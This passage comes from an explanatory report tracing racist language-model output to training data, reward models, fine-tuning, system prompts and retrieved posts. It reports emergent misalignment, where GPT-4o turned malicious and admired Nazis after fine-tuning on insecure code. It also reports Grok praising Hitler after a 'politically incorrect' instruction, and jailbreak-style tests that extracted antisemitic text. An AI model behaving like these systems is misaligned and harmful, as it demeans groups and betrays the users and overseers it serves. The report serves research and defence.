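| Least toxic | 92% | 49.6% | 4.8% | +1.4% |
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 3.9% | 0 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | 40.3% | 3.1% | −0.9% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | 2.4% | −1.6% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | 1.8% | −1.8% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | 1.2% | −5.2% |

Toxic output fell steadily as the filter became stricter. The top row is just as informative, because that model saw no additional toxic text, only less harmless text, so the toxic share grew, as it did with the careless filter above. The rise from 3.9% to 4.8% on identity prompts is within the margin of error. Similarly, leaving Wikipedia out of another training corpus, the Pile, raised a combined score for toxic output by 4%, although Wikipedia made up only about 2% of the text.

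The share of harmful text in the training data doesn't fully explain how much toxic output a model produces. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering C4 for quality increased toxic output, as one would expect if quality classifiers keep harmful text at a higher rate than other text. But removing the highest-quality documents also increased it, and they had no good explanation for this.

The strictest toxicity filter made the model worse at recognising toxic text. It also lowered the model's performance across a large set of question-answering tests by 2.7% on average, perhaps partly because the model had 39% less text to learn from. The results are also somewhat circular, because the experiment used Perspective both to choose which documents to delete and to grade the output. They therefore best show how to avoid what Perspective detects.

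### Adding 4chan text on purpose

If filtering weakens a model's ability to recognise toxicity, perhaps developers should leave some toxic text in. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice with different random starting points. Because the amount of C4 stayed constant, a loss of clean text can't explain the results.

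They tested the models on 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the collection that Gehman and colleagues built, and 3,000 from ToxiGen. ToxiGen contains benign and toxic statements about 13 groups, including ethnic minorities, sexual minorities and disabled people. Perspective again scored the output, this time from 0 to 100.

Before any further treatment, output generally became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in the training data rose to 20%. With 10% 4chan text, the toxicity score rose from 41.40 to 49.50 on ToxiGen and from 31.15 to 46.08 on RealToxicityPrompts. These results agree with the loss argument.

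Li and colleagues tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was a prompt asking for respectful output. Another was steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. For each of the model's attention heads (small components that pass information between tokens), they found the direction in which activity differs between toxic and non-toxic text. Then they pushed the activity of 30 heads away from toxicity, weakly, moderately or strongly. They also tried two kinds of post-training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better response in each of many pairs.

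| Treatment | Clean model: ToxiGen | Clean model: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean model: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Moderate steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
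| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

With every treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was less toxic than the one trained only on clean data. The difference was small after fine-tuning and large after DPO.

Li and colleagues explain this by how the model represents toxicity internally. A neural network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

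Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1, so a concept's entanglement is 0 if it has a direction to itself and 1 if it shares one completely. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and adding data that contained it reduced its entanglement. If filtering makes toxicity rare in the training data, the model may represent it in a direction that overlaps with harmless concepts, and suppressing toxicity will then damage those concepts too.

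The evidence for language models is less direct. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic statements from the activity of each attention head. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model whose training data was 25% 4chan text than in the clean model. However, the 4chan model had more heads whose classifiers were very accurate, and steering uses only the best 30 of 384 heads. The classifiers measure how easily toxic text can be separated from other text, not entanglement. The comparison also leaves out the 10% model, which steering improved most.

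Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text, as the loss columns show. Weak steering raised the 10% model's loss only from 2.62 to 2.65. Strong steering did serious damage, raising the loss to 3.23, which means that the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell from about 7% to 4%. When the two models had similar losses, much of the 10% model's advantage on RealToxicityPrompts disappeared. The clean model scored 13.33 with a loss of 2.88, and the 10% model scored 14.28 with a loss of 2.85. On ToxiGen the 10% model's advantage remained large, with a score of 8.19 against the clean model's 19.82.

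When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the clean model with the same steering. Li and colleagues warn that the right amount will differ for other models and describe 25% as an exaggerated amount.

The result is consistent with the loss argument, since the untreated model did get worse. But a developer who keeps toxic text is relying on later treatment to work and on nobody removing that treatment. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to force harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the 10% model. With strong steering, those rates fell to 46% and 38.5%.

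### Tracing toxic output to its training text

All of these experiments change large blocks of text. Influence functions work in the other direction: they start from an output and estimate which training examples made it more likely. Retraining the model without each example would answer the question directly, but would take far too long. An influence function approximates the answer from the finished model:

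influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, f for the log-probability of the output, and L for the loss on a training example x. The two gradients (∇) show how f and L change when the parameters change slightly. x gets a high score if the adjustments that make it more probable also make the output more probable. H describes the curvature of the loss over the whole training set, and corrects for how much each adjustment would worsen the model's other predictions.

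Coalson and colleagues first tried the standard method. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a billion tokens of web text, scored each example for its influence on a set of toxic outputs, deleted the highest-scoring examples and trained the model again. Deleting up to 10% of the examples reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Deleting half reduced it by a third, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

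The method had two weaknesses. Common words such as "the" received high scores, although they have nothing to do with toxicity, and a single score for a long document did not show which few sentences mattered. So Coalson and colleagues subtracted each example's influence on *non-toxic* outputs and scored individual tokens. They selected up to 2% of all tokens, including the immediate neighbours of high-scoring tokens. They kept the selected tokens in the data but reversed their sign in the loss, so that training made them less probable in their contexts.

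This worked much better. The table shows their results for Pythia-1B, as the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. One column comes from a standard toxicity classifier, and the other from a classifier trained to detect implicit toxicity, such as stereotyping without swear words.

| Training | Standard classifier | Implicit toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59% | 56% |
| Word-list filtering | 45% | 46% |
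| Toxicity filtering | 36% | 41% |
| DPO | 43% | 41% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 23% |

IF-Guide cut toxicity about ninefold on the standard measure but only by a factor of about 2.4 on the implicit one. Word lists and toxicity filters were also less effective against implicit toxicity. IF-Guide made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) from 18.7 to 22.2.

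The experiment can't show that 2% of the tokens caused nearly all the toxicity, because penalising toxic tokens teaches a model to avoid toxic language in general, wherever it learned it. IF-Guide is therefore more like Li and colleagues' approach than it seems, since both train the model on toxic text and use that text to make toxicity easier to suppress. Neither completely removes the model's ability to produce toxic text. When Coalson and colleagues reversed a single direction in the final layer of an IF-Guide model, it produced toxic text for essentially every prompt.

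An influence function traces only the outputs a researcher gives it, and Coalson and colleagues chose theirs with a toxicity classifier. A researcher tracing racism would have to start from racist outputs, including polite ones, and the training text behind those could be quite different.

### From toxicity to racism

The loss argument applies to any continuation, so if a racist sentence becomes more frequent after some phrase in the training text, the best-fitting model will give it a higher probability after that phrase. The experiments are harder to apply to racism, because nearly all of them measured toxicity.

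4chan posts contain a lot of swearing and racism. A model that learned only to swear from them would still get a higher toxicity score from Perspective. The ToxiGen prompts and the identity prompts that Longpre and colleagues used come closer to testing for racism because they concern particular groups, but Perspective still scored the answers, and the published averages combine race with gender, religion or disability.

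Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, measured stereotyping in small models trained on about 100 million words. An automatic classifier labelled 3.39% of the sentences in this corpus toxic or hateful. Removing all of these significantly reduced the models' preference for stereotyped sentences over their opposites. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed general performance equally but didn't reduce the preference as much, so the smaller corpus alone doesn't explain the reduction, and the toxic text did contribute to stereotyping.

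When Trhlik and colleagues had a larger model rewrite the toxic sentences politely, stereotyping fell surprisingly little. They suggest the larger model may have introduced its own biases. The polite versions may also have kept the stereotypes, as with the rewriting method described earlier.

This is the most direct evidence that toxic text produces more than rude language. But the models resemble BERT, an early type that mostly fills in missing words, and the bias score averages two benchmarks that cover gender, religion and other traits along with race, so it could hide a different result for race. For example, Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on 25 mixtures of data and found that leaving out Reddit raised the race score on one of the same two benchmarks and lowered it on the other. Reddit is mostly not hateful, so this doesn't test the effect of hateful text, but it does show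 that whether a change in data appears to reduce racial bias can depend on the benchmark.

The amounts of hateful text are also unrealistic. The GPT-4 Omni classification described earlier found that 0.2% to 0.3% of pages in the large web corpora promote hate or violence. A corpus with 10% 4chan text has perhaps thirty to fifty times that concentration. Text from a single forum is also much narrower in style than hateful text from across the web. An effect that is clear at 10% could be too small to notice at 0.3%, at least for prompts that give no hint of a hateful source.

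Most of the models in these experiments have between a hundred million and a few billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. It isn't obvious whether hateful training text would affect larger models more or less. In the worked example, a model that is better at recognising where a text comes from would give the demeaning continuation a probability close to 1% after an ordinary prompt and close to 60% after a hateful one, instead of something in between. If larger models behave this way, hateful training text would rarely affect their output in everyday use, and a tester who tried only polite prompts would badly underestimate its effect.

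## Racist output caused by later training, instructions and search results

A model can produce racist output even if its developer filtered the pretraining text carefully. Later training can add prejudices or bring out ones the model has already learned. The text the model receives in use can also trigger them.

### Human ratings and reward models

Many developers use people's preferences to improve a model after pretraining. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They can't read every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and produces a score, r. The usual formula for the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B is:

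P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one, and if one answer leads by 2, the predicted chance that the rater will prefer it is 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible, then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

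A reward model learns from raters' choices between answers, without being given the reasons for those choices. If raters mark down answers in African American English because they find the dialect rude, the reward model will learn to give it lower scores, and the language model trained on those scores will learn to avoid it.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 popular reward models for this problem. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used grammar and pronunciation rules to translate the texts from standard American English into African American English. All 17 reward models then picked the preferred answer less often. Accuracy fell by one to seven percentage points, four on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward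 model gave the higher score to a refusal when the prompt was in standard English, but to an answer that supplied a PIN when the translated prompt left out the word "is".

The evidence that reward models penalise African American English itself is less clear. All 17 gave higher scores to standard English answers than to the versions translated into the dialect, but speakers had rated one translation tool's output as only moderately natural (3.01 out of 5), so some of the penalty may be for awkward writing. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated. Six models favoured standard English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no significant preference. These texts were mostly tweets, which are quite unlike the answers that reward models usually score.

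Every reward model gave higher scores to answers in standard English, even when the prompt was in African American English. A chatbot trained on those scores would tend to answer in standard English whichever dialect the user wrote in. That isn't obviously a fault, because Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The drop in accuracy is harder to defend, because it means worse judgements about which answers are safe or helpful. But the experiment tested only the reward models, so it can't show how much of the drop would carry over to a language model trained with them.

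Safety training may introduce a different inequality. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, the same tasks but varied the cues to the user's identity. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be a Black man. When the request was in African American English, they almost never refused, but their answers were more negative, especially on politics and religion. Haq and Saldías suspect that safety training teaches models to react to explicit identity words. However, they didn't test the models before safety training. Every request in the dialect also began with the same sentence, and its wording may explain part of the result.

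### How training on bad code can bring out hostility

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a finished model on a narrow task, such as writing code for one company. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some of these answers expressed admiration for Nazis, according to *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. Giordani (2025) notes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the effect didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The effect seems to have depended on the assistant giving insecure code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

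Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and a leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, or "personas". In an invented example, a model's answers come from a helpful assistant 99% of the time and a malicious character 1% of the time. The assistant writes insecure code in 1% of its answers and the malicious character in 50%. By Bayes' rule, one training example of insecure code raises the probability of the malicious character to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If that character demeans an ethnic group in 20% of its answers to open questions, and the assistant does so in 0.1%, the chance of a racist answer rises from 0.3% to 19%, even though neither training example mentioned ethnicity. Real fine-tuning changes a model gradually and takes far more than two examples, but it could shift the balance between personas in the same direction.

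Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and checked which features had become more active. They named the most important one the "toxic persona". In ordinary web text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions behave better, which is good evidence that the feature helps cause the effect.

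The effect was also fairly easy to reverse. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, further training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its malicious answers.

If the persona comes from pretraining, fine-tuning on the right web pages might bring it out. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this on four open models. They found features similar to the toxic persona and searched a million web documents for those that activated them most. Many were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make the models malicious, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The persona may come from pretraining, but models seem more likely to adopt it when the fine-tuning examples show an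 assistant behaving that way.

Giordani's rival explanation is that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. This can't fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues saw about as much of it in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Some of the measured effect may not depend on harmful examples. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless but odd data about aesthetic and scatological preferences. They counted 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier experiment with insecure code.

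Changing the pretraining data may not prevent later training from causing racist output. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining text differed in what it said about AI, including one trained on filtered text. All four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. But none of the text had been filtered for racism, so a model trained without hateful pages might respond differently.

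Most of these studies used a single score for malicious answers, which reveals little about racism. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, scored discrimination separately. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model's rate of discriminatory answers rose from 10% to 28%, its shift would be 0.2. The table gives the average shift over the 13 datasets and the change in general ability.

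| Model | Shift in discrimination | Change in general ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.698 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.333 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.245 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.224 | −5.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.207 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.170 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.014 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.001 | +0.2 |

Six of the eight models became noticeably more discriminatory after fine-tuning. Part of Ministral's increase may reflect a loss of ability, because the test compares answers with a reference answer and a less capable model gets more answers wrong. The two newest models barely changed. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8's unusual architecture may have limited the effect of their fine-tuning method, so other methods might still affect the model.

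Training on insecure code produced an average shift in discrimination of 0.18, but the same models gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions researchers usually ask. A developer who relied on those questions would have missed the change. The averages cover discrimination in general, so they don't show how much of it concerned race or which ethnic groups it targeted.

### What happened to Grok

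Instructions can cause racist output without any further training. The best-known examples come from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation. The company said the change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*) and that someone had got around its review process (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025). Independent researchers produced similar replies by placing an instruction about "white genocide" before their prompts (Informed Comment,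 2025). An instruction alone can therefore cause such replies, though the exact wording of the one added to Grok's system prompt is unknown.

xAI later published Grok's system prompts, as The Decoder (2025) reports, so outsiders could see some of what changed before the next episode. Over the 4 July weekend, the company told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". It also repeated a phrase that neo-Nazis use against Jews more than 100 times in an hour, members of the US Congress wrote in a letter published as Senator Hickenlooper's office's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). xAI removed the instruction on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself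 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

xAI gave a different explanation, saying that a software update late on 7 July had brought back a set of "deprecated instructions", according to a statement quoted by The Post Millennial. It added that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The Forward reports that one of the instructions in use told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

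That may explain what triggered the episode, but not where the antisemitism came from. The May instruction concerned a specific political topic, but the published July instructions gave Grok permission to offend without mentioning Jews, so the choice of target must have come from its training or from other text in its input. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised, since developers initially train these models on unfiltered online data and the new instructions seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content.

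Microsoft had a similar failure in 2016, when it withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day because users had led it to post racist and antisemitic messages. The technology has since changed, but Julia Stoyanovich of New York University sees the same difficulty in moderating hate speech, NYU reports in *Grok controversies raise questions about moderating, regulating AI content*.

### Search results and posts

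When a chatbot searches the web or reads a thread of posts, software adds that material to the text from which the model predicts its answer. Even if the user's question is neutral, a thread from a racist forum can make a demeaning answer much more likely, just as a prompt that resembles such a thread does.

If the model summarises a racist claim from a web page without attributing it, readers will take the claim as the chatbot's own answer. Retraining the model may not help much, because the page and the search results can change at any time.

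Grok's July posts are the clearest public case. xAI said the faulty code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. But this is the company's own account, and Grok's instructions had changed at the same time, so it can't establish what effect the user posts would have had without that change.

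### Deliberate requests and unprompted output

Some users try to get racist text out of a model. For *The Safety Divide*, researchers at the Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, posed as malicious users and easily got several open models to write antisemitic material, including arguments for Holocaust denial. Such a test measures how well a model resists people who want racist text, not how often other users will see it.

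A model's answer to a request for hostile text can still reflect what it learned. Ashiqur KhudaBukhsh of the Rochester Institute of Technology and colleagues repeatedly asked models to make a statement "more toxic", and some readily produced antisemitic answers, ABC News reports. Jews were among the three groups the models attacked most. Even when the first statement was about a very different group, the models began attacking Jews within two or three steps, KhudaBukhsh told CNN in remarks quoted by The Week's *Grok brings to light wider AI antisemitism*. The request explains the toxicity of these answers, but it didn't specify Jews as the target, so that choice probably reflects the models' training.

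Other prejudice appears when nobody asks for it. Jewish News' *AI chatbots found to mirror antisemitic stereotypes, Israeli study warns* reports that researchers from Ben-Gurion University and Tel Aviv University had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, write hundreds of fictional biographies. The biographies portrayed Jews as highly competent but lacking in warmth, according to The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*. The researchers found similar results with DeepSeek and Mistral models, Jewish News reports. This stereotype is much milder than a call for violence, but it can reach someone who only wanted help with a short story.

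The likelihood of harm from deliberate requests for racist content depends on how many people make them and what they do with the answers, while the likelihood of harm from unprompted racist output depends mainly on how many people use the model for ordinary tasks.

### How to find the source of a particular output

To find out why a model produced a racist answer, an investigator needs a complete record of the instructions, the conversation and any retrieved text the model received. The investigator can then change one of these at a time and run the model again. A single run isn't informative, and even after 300 runs without a racist answer, the investigator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%.

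Changing one thing at a time can also mislead if two sources work together. Suppose someone reruns a chatbot many times with and without a provocative instruction, and with and without hostile posts. The invented figures below are the shares of racist answers:

| | Ordinary posts | Hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction | 0.1% | 2% |
| Provocative instruction | 1% | 30% |

The instruction alone adds 0.9 percentage points and the posts alone add 1.9, but together they add 29.9, so neither can sensibly be called the main cause. The developer could prevent most of the racist answers by fixing either one.

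If the answers remain racist with ordinary instructions, no retrieved text and a neutrally worded request, the likely source is the model's training. The investigator can look for the stage responsible by giving the same prompt to earlier versions of the model. An output that first becomes common after fine-tuning probably comes from that stage, especially if a copy fine-tuned on the same questions with good answers doesn't produce it. Domingues and colleagues used such copies as controls for 12 of their 13 datasets. To test for an effect of human feedback, the investigator can check whether the reward model scores the racist answer above an acceptable one. If the base model already produces the answer, the source is probably pretraining, and influence functions can help find the text responsible. Comparisons with the base model are less precise, because it hasn't learned to answer questions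 as a chatbot does.

Usually only the developer can do all of this, since outsiders rarely have the records or the earlier versions. For Grok in July 2025, even the timing doesn't help much to identify the cause. xAI said the faulty update was active for 16 hours, so it ended on 8 July, the same day the company removed the "politically incorrect" instruction. A more useful test would be to give another company's model Grok's instructions and the posts Grok had read. If that model didn't produce antisemitic replies, Grok's training was probably part of the cause, even if the update triggered its replies.

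## What counts as racism and how its five forms differ

An investigator who traces an output to its source still has to decide whether the output is racist. Many people think of racism as hatred or contempt, which a language model may not be capable of feeling.

According to Blum (2004), in *What Do Accounts of "Racism" Do?*, European social scientists coined the word "racism" in response to Nazism, and Americans began using it widely about the treatment of Black people only in the 1960s. It first meant the doctrine that biology makes some races superior to others. Most people now find that definition too narrow, since it would exclude an estate agent who keeps Black buyers away from a street because the neighbours don't want them there. Scholars have proposed several replacements, which differ on whether a machine can be racist.

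Suppose a professor gives a chatbot friendly notes about a Black student and asks for a reference letter. The draft calls the student "surprisingly articulate", although nothing in the notes suggests surprise. The phrase is a compliment, but it implies that Black people don't usually speak well. Suppose also that the model has no feelings or intentions and produced the phrase only because of patterns in its training text.

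### Racism as ill will or disregard

The philosopher Jorge Garcia's 1996 article "The Heart of Racism", which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Racism in the Heart* (2014) quotes at length, defines racism as a vicious lack of concern or respect for people because of their race. A racist may want to injure them, or may not bother to avoid it. In his view, an institution is racist only if someone's ill will or disregard has shaped it. Garcia imagines hostile aliens who attack Africa for its minerals. Most of their victims are Black, but the attack isn't racist because the aliens don't care about race.

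This account explains why racism is always wrong. It also covers the isolated bigot who hates a whole race but never gets the chance to harm anyone.

On a strict reading of Garcia's account, the letter isn't racist, because he counts offensive speech as racist only if racial hatred motivates it. But he allows an extended sense in which an act is "poisoned by racism" that lies in other people's hearts. He also describes officials who carry out a policy without understanding that their predecessors designed it to disadvantage a racial group. A model that repeats what hateful people wrote is a bit like those officials. The problem with applying the extended sense is that the letter would be racist if the model had learned the phrase from contemptuous writers, but perhaps not if it had learned it from well-meaning writers with low expectations. The student can't know which, and even the developer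 could only estimate it.

Blum thinks Garcia overlooks the content of what people say. The proposition that Black people are subhuman is repulsive whatever leads someone to believe it. In *I'm Not a Racist, But…*, Blum (2002) makes the same point about jokes, symbols and remarks, which are racist if they portray a racial group as inferior or as a fit target for hatred. A child who wears his brother's Confederate flag hat may not know what the flag means, but the flag is still a racist symbol. This test works just as well for a machine's output, since it requires only a text and an understanding of what the text conveys.

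Kindly racism is also a problem for Garcia's account. In 1860 Jefferson Davis, later president of the Confederacy, defended slavery as a form of government for people he considered unfit to govern themselves, and denied that it was cruel. Garcia can reply that regarding people as inferior is itself a kind of disregard. Blum answers that hating people and looking down on them are wrong for different reasons, and that someone can do either without the other. The letter is far less wrong than Davis's defense of slavery, but it is also condescending without being hostile.

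Sometimes a remark is insulting because the speaker didn't intend anything by it. In *The Racial Veil*, Hernandez quotes the psychiatrist Frantz Fanon on white people who talked down to a Black man without thinking about it. Fanon objected to how easily they classified him as primitive. This is harder to apply to a model, because Fanon's speakers could have taken more care. In the case of the letter, the careless person would be the professor who signed it without reading it properly, or the developer who didn't test how the model describes Black people.

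### Racism as ideology

Tommie Shelby, another philosopher, thinks that focusing on what is in individuals' hearts can mislead us. *Is Racism in the "Heart"?* (Shelby, 2002) defines racism as a type of ideology, by which he means a widely accepted but illusory system of belief that helps establish or reinforce oppression. For example, the idea that Black people were naturally inferior made slavery and colonial rule, and later segregation, look justified.

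Shelby has two main objections to Garcia. The first is that it is difficult to identify an attitude as racist without referring to racist beliefs. The second is that people can take part in racial oppression without hating anyone, as the professor who signs the letter might be doing.

On Shelby's account, a model's text can contribute to racism even if the model believes nothing. The phrase "surprisingly articulate" passes on a false belief that many people already hold, and that belief makes it seem natural for employers to hire fewer Black people for jobs that involve talking. One unread draft does very little to spread the belief, but a model that writes thousands of such letters does more.

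The philosopher César Cabezas explains that critics of an ideology can also object to why people adopt it, for instance to preserve a flattering view of themselves or a dominant social position. That criticism may apply to the people who wrote a model's training text, but it doesn't apply to the model, which has no position to protect and only learned what those people tended to write.

The ideology account is harder to apply to outputs that contain no claims. If hiring software gives slightly lower scores to applicants with typically Black names, the scores don't state a belief, and it seems strained to say they imply one. *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements* (Haslanger, 2017) gives a broader account, in which racism consists of practices, attitudes, social meanings and material conditions that reinforce one another. On this account, the letter would be racist mainly because of its meaning,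 and the scores mainly because of the practice they belong to.

### Racism and the social system

The sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva objects to treating racism as only a set of ideas in people's heads. On that view, researchers could measure racism by asking white people how strongly they would object to a relative bringing a Black friend home for dinner. But the answers can improve while Black people continue to have worse prospects than white people.

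Bonilla-Silva (1997), in *Rethinking Racism*, begins instead with what he calls racialised social systems, societies that place people in racial categories and give some categories more money, power and respect than others. All the relations and practices that do this make up the society's racial structure. The more the races differ in their life chances, the more racialised the society is. He argues that in the United States the practices that maintain this inequality have become increasingly covert, form part of the normal operation of institutions, avoid racial language and are invisible to most white people. The hiring software fits this description very well, even if nobody at the company means any harm.

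Bonilla-Silva reserves the word "racism" for ideology, the stereotypes and racial notions that rationalise the racial system. On his terms, the phrase in the letter is racism, while any jobs that Black applicants lose because of such letters are part of the racial structure. The two are closely connected. He notes that white Americans' ideas about what Black people are like still make it difficult for them to deal with Black lawyers and professors.

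He also claims that a stereotype disappears once it stops reflecting a group's position in society. The idea that the Irish are stupid, for example, has nearly vanished since the 1940s as Irish Americans have become better educated. Language models may complicate this claim, because a model trained on old books can repeat a stereotype that most people no longer believe.

Some writers go further than Bonilla-Silva and define racism simply as a system of advantage based on race. Blum objects with the example of two white homeowners. One dislikes Black people and falsely tells a Black buyer that her house is already sold. The other has no such dislike but expects prices to fall as more Black families arrive, so she sells early, to a Black buyer, and adds to white flight. The second may do more to segregate the neighbourhood, but the first has behaved worse, so contribution to the system can't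 be the only measure of a racial wrong. Likewise, a chatbot that racially abuses a user at home is plainly racist, even though the abuse may have no effect on anyone's job or housing.

So an output can be racist because of what it conveys, and a practice can be racially unjust because of what it does, even if nobody intended either. Intent still matters when we blame people. Blum compares adults who fail to recognise their own racist remarks to people who injure someone through negligence. A developer who releases a hiring tool without checking how it treats Black applicants could be similarly negligent. But calling the model "a racist" would be a mistake. In Blum's view, that term implies a settled character, such as ingrained bigotry or contempt, and someone can make a racist remark without having that character.

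### How widely to use the word

Blum worries that people now call almost anything that goes wrong between races "racist". The word then loses its force, and people come to assume that whatever isn't racist is fine. He gives the example of Ms Verano, a fictional white teacher who is fair to all her pupils but uneasy with Black parents. She listens less carefully to these parents, learns less about their children and so does less for the children. Blum thinks this is wrong, but that she is not a racist and has no racist motives.

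When a model gives an ethnic group worse answers because of gaps in its training text, the case resembles Ms Verano's because the group is served badly, but not out of contempt. Blum would have us describe it that way. In his later essay, he even suggests that we stop using the words "racism" and "racist" for a while, to see whether other words describe each wrong better.

Shelby replies that a definition should serve the fight against racism, and that Blum gives too little weight to the value of a broad definition to the people most exposed to racism. Shelby defends a broad definition in *Racism, Moralism, and Social Criticism* (2014). According to Liao and Hansen's *Conceptual Inflation* (2026), Michael Hardimon adds that a narrow definition leaves out racial indifference and microaggressions, and puts too much weight on white people's sensitivities.

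Another reply is that ordinary speakers already make the distinctions Blum wants. In *'Extremely Racist' and 'Incredibly Sexist'* (2023), Liao and Hansen searched 1.9 billion words from websites in twenty countries and found that people say "slightly racist" far more often than "almost racist". This suggests that "racist" works like "dirty", which applies to anything with a little dirt on it, and that speakers use other words to show how bad a case is. The finding is good evidence of what the word means now, but not of whether it shocks people less than it used to, which is a large part of Blum's concern.

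The dispute over definitions matters less when an assessor describes what a model's output does. Whichever definition is right, a note that the model "describes Black candidates' fluency as surprising in a third of letters" keeps the information Blum cares about, which the word "racist" alone would leave out.

### Jones's three levels

The best-known division of racism into forms comes from medicine. Camara Jones, a doctor and epidemiologist, wanted to explain why health in the United States differs by race. Jones (2000), in *Levels of Racism*, distinguishes three levels:

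- **Institutionalised racism** is "differential access to the goods, services, and opportunities of society by race". It includes unequal schools, housing and medical care, and also unequal access to information and political power.
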